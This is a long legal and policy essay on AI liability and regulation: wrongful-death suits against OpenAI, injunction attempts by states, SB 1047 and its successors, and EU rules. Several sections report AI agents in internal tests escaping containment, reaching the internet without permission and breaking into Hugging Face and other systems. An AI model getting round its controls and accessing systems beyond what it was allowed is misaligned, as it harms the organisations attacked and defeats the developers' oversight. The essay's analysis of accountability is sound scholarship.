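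Causation is harder to prove when the harm also depends on a user's decision. Courts have traditionally treated a suicide or a crime as breaking the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. OpenAI relies on this in *Raine*, where it blames a teenager's suicide on his misuse of ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In a related argument about the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it says it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information. OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss the claims after survivors and victims' families revised them (Mathur-Ashton, 25 November 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

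Evidence that the company knew about a particular user makes foreseeability easier to establish. Michigan Public (2026) reports on seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The families say the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" and that OpenAI did not tell the authorities. Since 1976, California has required therapists to take reasonable steps when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Extending a similar duty to chatbots might prevent some attacks, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would also mistakenly report many who were writing fiction or venting anger.

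Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and separate lawsuits in state and federal court concern whether his conversations with ChatGPT contributed to each death. OpenAI asked for the federal case to be dismissed or paused because of the state case. A judge refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

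Agents such as those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 raise a different problem, because no user or employee told them to break in. Product liability fits badly, since OpenAI was testing the models internally and had not sold them to the victim. The federal anti-hacking law requires intentional access, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet. Negligence fits better because the claim concerns OpenAI's own carelessness in containing its models, so the agents' intentions don't matter. But American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, and most losses from hacking are financial.

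Courts could instead treat the work as abnormally dangerous, as they treat blasting with explosives, and hold the developer liable however careful it was. They would have to find that serious danger remains even with reasonable care and that the activity is not in common use. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

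### Why even a certain lawsuit may deter too little

Suppose the law were perfectly clear and every victim could sue. A developer can buy a $6 billion safeguard that reduces the chance of a $2 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm falls from $20 billion to $10 billion, so society gains $10 billion at a cost of $6 billion. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, it can lose no more than that. Its expected damages fall from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, so it would spend $6 billion to save $0.5 billion.

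The result also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, the company pays for a disaster whether or not it bought the safeguard. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless, so buying the safeguard could remove its liability. The table assumes a court would consider it careless to leave out the safeguard.

| Most the company could pay | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence |
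|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $600 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| $2 trillion | $10 billion | $20 billion |

The company breaks even on the safeguard at $600 billion under negligence and at $1.2 trillion under strict liability. Negligence can therefore deter a judgment-proof company better than strict liability can. This advantage disappears if the court doesn't know to expect the safeguard, because the company can then leave it out without being found negligent.

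Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause take too little care under strict liability. They also engage in the dangerous activity too much, because others bear part of the harm. Under negligence, they may take proper care if they have enough wealth to lose, but will take too little if they don't.

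OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion would put it just above the higher threshold in this example. However, a court cannot collect a company's valuation as damages, and investors would probably value OpenAI at far less after its model caused a $2 trillion disaster. Alphabet could pay more because it has other profitable businesses. Lawsuits could not compensate anyone for human extinction, because there would be no survivors.

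Some economists worry that making a developer pay for every harm could discourage useful work, because the developer captures only part of the benefit when its model helps someone find a new drug. This is a good reason to be careful about imposing liability for small harms that accompany large benefits. The argument is much less persuasive for a safeguard like the one above, which benefits society by more than it costs.

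One remedy is to make companies prove before they start that they have enough assets or insurance. Insurance cannot cover losses beyond what insurers can pay, and a minimum of $2 trillion in assets would leave the field to very few firms. Another remedy is to make owners or managers pay as well, which would give them more to lose. Officers and directors are normally liable for their company's violations only if they took part in wrongdoing or completely neglected their supervisory duties (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, *Corporate Governance 2026*, 2026). Even if the law changed, Altman's personal fortune would cover very little of the damage, though the prospect of losing it might affect his decisions.

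Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. For example, if one in every thousand break-ins by AI agents caused a $2 trillion disaster, a company worth $100 billion would be unable to pay $1.9 trillion of the damages. Under his proposal, a court would add a thousandth of that shortfall, $1.9 billion, to the damages for each ordinary break-in, so that the company pays for the larger risk while it still can.

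But a jury would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand figure, and experts disagree about such figures by very large factors. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the victim of a break-in lost $5 million, this guidance would probably limit punitive damages to about $45 million, far below $1.9 billion. Legislators would have to create the remedy for it to work as Weil intends.

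Regulation can require safeguards before anyone is hurt. Shavell argued in 1984 that it works better than liability when companies could not pay for the harm or might not be sued, and that liability works better when companies know more about the danger than officials do. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, which favours using both regulation and liability. Regulators could require the precautions they understand, and the threat of damages would give companies a reason to address dangers that only they know about.

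### What judges ordered and what companies chose to change

*Raine* began in August 2025 and was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court agreed in February 2026 to handle twelve such cases together. The order in San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also paused the cases until a trial judge could take charge. The Raines opposed joint handling, although it spares the court from hearing the same experts in each case.

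The families' cases against OpenAI were still unresolved on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The article described a father from Lebanon who blames ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son. The table shows what courts have done in the main private cases and, separately, what the companies did while those cases were pending.

| Case | What the court did | What the company did |
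|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Let most of the claims proceed in May 2025 | Character Technologies ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025; it and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| *Raine* | Has not decided liability | OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began work on estimating users' ages |
| A stalking victim's suit | Ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep one man's account locked until 6 May | OpenAI had already suspended the account |
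| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | Ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted | OpenAI objected but complied until the duty ended that September |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Found that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not lawful; gave a settlement preliminary approval in September 2025 | Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files |

The closest a court has come to restraining a chatbot for safety reasons is an order keeping an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a woman who feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. The judge acted within days after she sued, but the order covered only one user and left the model unchanged.

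The companies' own changes went further than anything the courts ordered. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it would soon introduce parental controls and referred to recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis. The controls were a change of procedure (level 2). OpenAI also changed how its models reply to people in distress. This alters what it releases, so it would be level 3 if the suit caused it. The suit probably contributed, given the timing, but attorneys general and senators were also pressing OpenAI over the same deaths.

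There is less evidence that lawsuits led OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, the model central to many of the families' claims. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, the day after Wan's death and long before her parents sued. OpenAI also had newer models and said few people still chose GPT-4o. Character Technologies took a more drastic step by closing its main feature to minors, but it is much smaller than the frontier developers and trains less capable models.

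*Bartz* shows how much a lawsuit can cost a developer when the law is clear. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each registered work that someone knowingly infringes, and the authors did not have to prove what they had lost. With about 480,000 books in the case, Anthropic could have owed as much as $72 billion, but it settled for around $3,000 a book.

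A family suing over a death has none of these advantages. It has to prove that the product was defective, that the defect caused the death, and how much the loss is worth, and it can rarely join hundreds of thousands of similar claimants. Yet *Bartz* did not slow Anthropic's research either. Anthropic did not have to retire or retrain a model, and it had started buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. The case made one way of acquiring data expensive but left the lawful ways open.

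### Attempts to stop development in 2026

Courts award damages after the harm, and plaintiffs can collect only what the company is able to pay. An injunction, a court order to stop an activity, can come before the harm and does not depend on the company's wealth, so it could avoid the judgment-proof problem. In 2026, Florida, eight other states and a group of nonprofits asked courts for injunctions.

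Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June for negligence, deceptive trade practices and violations of product liability law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of suppressing internal safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT to children. Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation in April, after prosecutors reviewed the Florida State gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*.

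On 28 September Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails while the case continued. In its motion, the state listed the attack on Hugging Face, another on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack American government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The state also asked the court to make OpenAI stop ChatGPT from speaking in the first person and prolonging conversations, and to make the company keep minors in Florida from using it.

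A claimant seeking a temporary injunction in Florida usually has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. The list of incidents is good evidence of danger, but it is harder to connect to a suit that began as a complaint about misleading consumers and harming children. A promise that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers has little to do with how OpenAI contains an unreleased model.

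OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The pause began before Florida filed its motion, so the motion did not cause it. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after the filing, with safeguards it had chosen itself. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

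On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT encourages delusions and self-harm and that OpenAI misled people about its safety. The states are seeking penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

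A judge would find that last demand hard to enforce because an injunction has to be clear enough for the company to know what would violate it, and there is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned. A court could more easily order OpenAI to let an outside tester check its containment before each large training run. The order would still bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could carry on.

The states' consumer claims are more likely to lead to changes. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) cites Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protection for children on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers the same month, so some of the states' complaints may concern features it has since changed. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that several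 of the new protections did not work as intended.

Nonprofits including Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued on 12 November in San Francisco. They named all five leading developers, which avoids restraining only one. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes their claim that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems". The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the health or comfort of a whole community.

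Private groups would find it hard to sue on either ground. The unfair practices law requires a claimant to have lost money or property, although California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation met this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice. A private party suing for public nuisance usually needs an injury different in kind from everyone else's, but everyone shares the danger of a disaster that would kill everybody. A state attorney general would face neither obstacle.

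The nonprofits also use executives' public warnings about catastrophe as evidence against their companies. This is fair, since a company that knows of a danger has more reason to guard against it. But if the tactic works, company lawyers may advise executives to say less about risk, and legislators and the public would lose one of their few sources of inside opinion.

### An antitrust suit against slowing down

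Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google on 18 September. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They mainly cite Altman, Musk and Hassabis's public support for Amodei's essay on the day he published it, along with the employees' July letter. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country.

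American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The subscribers must prove that there was an agreement, which is difficult because companies may lawfully reach the same conclusion independently and say so in public. OpenAI released new models in November, which also makes it harder to show that subscribers lost anything.

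The suit could still discourage the kind of coordination Amodei proposed. He had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, since they could use it to collude. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. But each company says it can't slow down much while its rivals continue, so a rule that allows only separate pauses will probably produce short ones.

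### Official inquiries

A regulator can compel a company to answer questions without first proving that it broke the law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Such an order only produces information (level 1), and the FTC must bring a separate case to punish anyone. The FTC had also been investigating OpenAI since 2023 over its handling of personal data and false statements about people, with no publicly known result.

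Matthew Raine, Adam's father, and Megan Garcia, the mother who brought the *Garcia* case, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Hours before the hearing, Altman announced that ChatGPT would try to identify users under 18 and would refuse to flirt or discuss methods of suicide with them. The hearing had no power to require these changes, but it gave OpenAI a deadline because the company knew when senators would be asking about the subject on television.

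Hawley had opened an inquiry into Meta a month earlier, after Reuters published Meta's internal rules allowing its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within two weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. This is level 3 because Meta changed how it trained its models. Reuters deserves at least as much credit as Hawley, since its questions had led Meta to delete the passages before he acted.

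In September 2024, a Meta executive told an Australian Senate committee on AI that the company had not trained its models on public posts that Australian adults had written since 2007, then admitted under further questioning that it had. The committee recommended a dedicated AI law, but the government decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws. The inquiry is not known to have changed what Meta did with the posts.

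Italy's data protection authority had more direct power. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and an age check. The order stopped a product that was already on sale, which is level 4 within Italy. However, the reason was privacy, and OpenAI kept training elsewhere.

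### Liability law in the European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who could not examine the system that had harmed them. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's behaviour, the court would have presumed that the breach caused that behaviour. Claimants could also have obtained evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over AI therefore remain subject to each country's own rules.

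The EU's revised Product Liability Directive survived and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still debating that question. The maker is liable without proof of carelessness and remains responsible for later updates that it controls. Courts can order it to disclose evidence. If the technology is too complex for a claimant to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows it is likely, and the company then has to disprove it.

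Under the directive, a company can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the product, although member states may limit this defence. Developers admit that they do not fully understand how their models work, so they may try to use it often. Claimants could answer that a general tendency to escape control or deceive testers is already well known, even if nobody predicted the particular accident.

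The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the July attack. A hospital could not use it if a model destroyed its records, but a patient who received the wrong treatment as a result could sue.

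## The veto of SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to make developers of the largest AI models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, rather than leave them to the courts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). California, New York and Illinois have since passed weaker laws that mainly require developers to publish safety rules and follow them. Only California's is in force so far, and no fines under it are publicly known.

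### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that spent $2 million fine-tuning a large model would have had no duties as a developer. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the minimum costs.

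The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included equally serious harm from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

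Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down promptly. The developer would also have needed a written safety protocol that described when it would shut the model down and was specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies the developer controlled, not to copies that others had downloaded after a public release.

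Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm. The bill would have banned the release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had to publish the auditor's report with secrets removed. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The whistleblower rules would have protected contractors as well as employees, and would have covered reports of dangers that broke no law.

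The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction without waiting for a catastrophe. Fines would have required a violation that caused injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, that is $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one. If related companies had arranged their structure to avoid liability, a court could have made them all pay, which would have made it harder for a rich parent company to avoid payment by leaving the liability with a subsidiary that had too little money.

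### How the bill passed

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version that would have created a state body to oversee the development of frontier AI models. The Senate approved the bill 32 to 1 that spring, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

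Wiener and his colleagues then narrowed the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between early June and late August. The most important changes came in August, after Anthropic asked Wiener to drop the new agency and to limit penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. The legislature replaced the agency with a nine-member board that would approve regulations. Developers would no longer have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this.

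OpenAI opposed the bill even after these changes. It argued that Congress should regulate such risks and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some of its models, and it feared liability for what other people did with them. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered, supported the bill, though he called the decision tough.

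Investors also campaigned against the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up programme Y Combinator warned founders that they could go to prison. The warning was misleading because the perjury provision applied only to people who knowingly lied. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Its supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union and more than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers.

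The Assembly approved the final version by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding the veto required two thirds of each house. The bill had been six votes short of that in the Assembly, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor for more than forty years.

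### Do the governor's reasons hold up?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection was reasonable, since a small model trained on biological data might help someone design a virus, and the bill's fixed $100 million minimum for training cost would have excluded it permanently. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of a strong general-purpose model.

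But legislators would normally fix this problem by covering more models, and Newsom later signed a law with the same gap. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both SB 1047 and SB 53 would cover.

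Newsom also criticised SB 1047 for ignoring where people used a model and applying the same standards to a large system that performed basic tasks as to one that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This objection is sensible for rules on products such as hiring software, where the harm depends on the use, but less persuasive for a general-purpose model, because the same model can summarise an email and attack a server. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before the company had deployed them.

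Newsom's third reason was that any solution should rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He acted on this by appointing a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The group found that the evidence of catastrophic risk had grown, and it recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The veto message was therefore more than an excuse for doing nothing. However, SB 1047 would itself have produced the kind of evidence Newsom called for, through test records, audits and incident reports.

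Newsom also wanted rules that could adapt to a technology "still in its infancy". SB 1047 was more adaptable than this objection implies, since it would have required reasonable care rather than particular safeguards, and developers would have reviewed their protocols every year. He rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments, agreeing that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepting that the state might have to act without Congress.

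### The case against the bill, and the case for it

Opponents had better arguments than the ones in Newsom's message. Their most serious argument concerned models with published weights. If a company released such a model with good safeguards, a stranger could remove them with $50,000 of further training and use the model in a cyberattack. The company could not monitor or switch off the stranger's copy, yet prosecutors could argue that releasing the model had materially enabled the attack. The safest response would have been not to publish weights, which university researchers and small companies rely on. Newsom had raised this concern at a conference shortly before the veto but left it out of his message.

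Read literally, SB 1047's definition of a modified copy included a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap modifications that critics feared most. The legislature probably did not intend this, and developers would have had to guess how a court would read the definition.

The phrase "unreasonable risk" was also hard to apply. A developer might estimate a one-in-a-million chance that its model would help kill thousands of people, while an outside expert estimated one in a thousand, and neither could prove their estimate. A court would have compared the company's protocol with those of its competitors, so if every developer had loosened its rules, as several did in 2025 and 2026, the legal standard could have fallen too. Finding qualified auditors would also have been difficult, because hardly anyone had experience auditing frontier AI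 and the first audits were due in 2026.

CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, predicted that the bill would stifle innovation and endanger California's position as a global centre for it. Nobody can test this prediction, but SB 53 has not had that effect. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 per cent of the American total. Because SB 53 costs companies much less than SB 1047 would have, these figures show only that a light law did not drive investors away.

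Supporters could reply that negligence law already relies on the same vague standard of reasonable care. The bill would have let the attorney general enforce that standard before a disaster, when even an insolvent company can still change course. Its ban on risky releases resembled what most of the developers had promised at the Seoul summit. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), by Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, called the bill the country's "most promising opportunity" for such guardrails.

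The objections about vagueness and published weights apply mainly to the ban on risky releases and are much weaker against the requirements for written protocols, audits and incident reports. If Newsom thought the ban unworkable, he could have offered to sign a bill that kept the other provisions, but the law he signed in 2025 required no audits and had a much narrower duty to report incidents.

### What California, New York and Illinois passed instead

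The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). An earlier draft would have required audits starting in 2030, to give a new auditing profession time to develop, but the legislature removed the requirement.

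SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and to publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, according to AGORA's copy of the text, *California SB 53* (2025). Developers can still weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A company that promises to delay dangerous models can therefore be fined for breaking that promise, but not for withdrawing it first.

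In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its original version banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

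The amendments removed the ban rather than making it more specific. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments also dropped the audits and whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, whereas California allows 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger. A new office in New York's financial regulator can write further rules, so it could strengthen some reporting duties without a new law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

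Illinois revived SB 1047's audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in early July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits will begin in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

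The table compares the largest fines with revenue of $40 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. The SB 1047 figure is based on a hypothetical model that cost $1 billion to train.

| Law | Outside audit | Maximum fine | Share of $40 billion | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yearly from 2026 | 10%, then 30%, of the model's computing cost | 0.25%, then 0.75% | Fines from January 2026 |
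| RAISE Act, original version | Yearly | $10 million, then $30 million | 0.025%, then 0.075% | Replaced before it applied |
| SB 53 | None | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | None | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.0025%, then 0.0075% | January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.0025%, then 0.0075% | January 2027 |

At that rate OpenAI earns $1 million about every 13 minutes. A $1 million fine would not make it delay a model, though the bad publicity might. Each violation would be fined separately, so the total could be higher. Even for a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

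Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, address the shortage of auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), in its original form, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against injury claims. This would have rewarded developers for accepting outside checks, but the certifiers would have had a reason to be lenient because they would have competed for developers' business.

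### Enforcement in 2026

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "high" cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by ignoring its own framework, which the group said required extra safeguards against such a model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

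The dispute shows that enforcing SB 53 depends heavily on how a company words its framework. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and he would have had to prove that the stricter reading of OpenAI's sentence was correct. California took no public action. OpenAI has since published a separate, narrower framework for complying with the law.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face in July. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm on a catastrophic scale. That leaves the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did get round controls, but the company could argue that they had not deceived anyone or that the risk of a catastrophe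 had not risen.

SB 1047 defined incidents much more broadly. They included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI staff noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Under SB 1047, the company would arguably have had to tell the attorney general within three days, which would have been more than a month before the attack.

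Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed reports under SB 53, because the law exempts those reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary from January 2027, without naming companies. This secrecy protects trade secrets and may encourage companies to report more, but it also means voters cannot tell whether the law is working.

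California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used his general powers to investigate the attack. At the end of September 2026, he served OpenAI with a subpoena about a wider set of cyber incidents, as the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint request by several other states for information from OpenAI.

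California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and its controlling nonprofit on 16 November. The opening page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, but refused to give details of every incident and answered subpoenas largely with public material.

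If that is accurate, SB 53 had not given California's attorney general clear information about what was happening inside the company. OpenAI disputes that it stonewalled. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that it had published detailed reports and would keep working with Bonta's office, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. No judge had issued such an order in the case by the end of November.

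Meanwhile, OpenAI had proposed in August that California strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Engadget writes that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047. Although the proposal would mostly require competitors to do what OpenAI was already doing after the attack, it would close a real gap.

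The European Union has much stronger powers on paper. Its AI Act presumes that general-purpose models pose systemic risk if training them took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, restrict its availability in the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the limit for one violation of SB 53.

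The Commission is not publicly known to have fined a frontier developer or removed a model under these powers, which were less than four months old at the end of November. The Act covers models that companies place on the European market, so it is uncertain how far it applies to an experimental model that a company uses only in its own tests in America.

### Attempts to overrule the states

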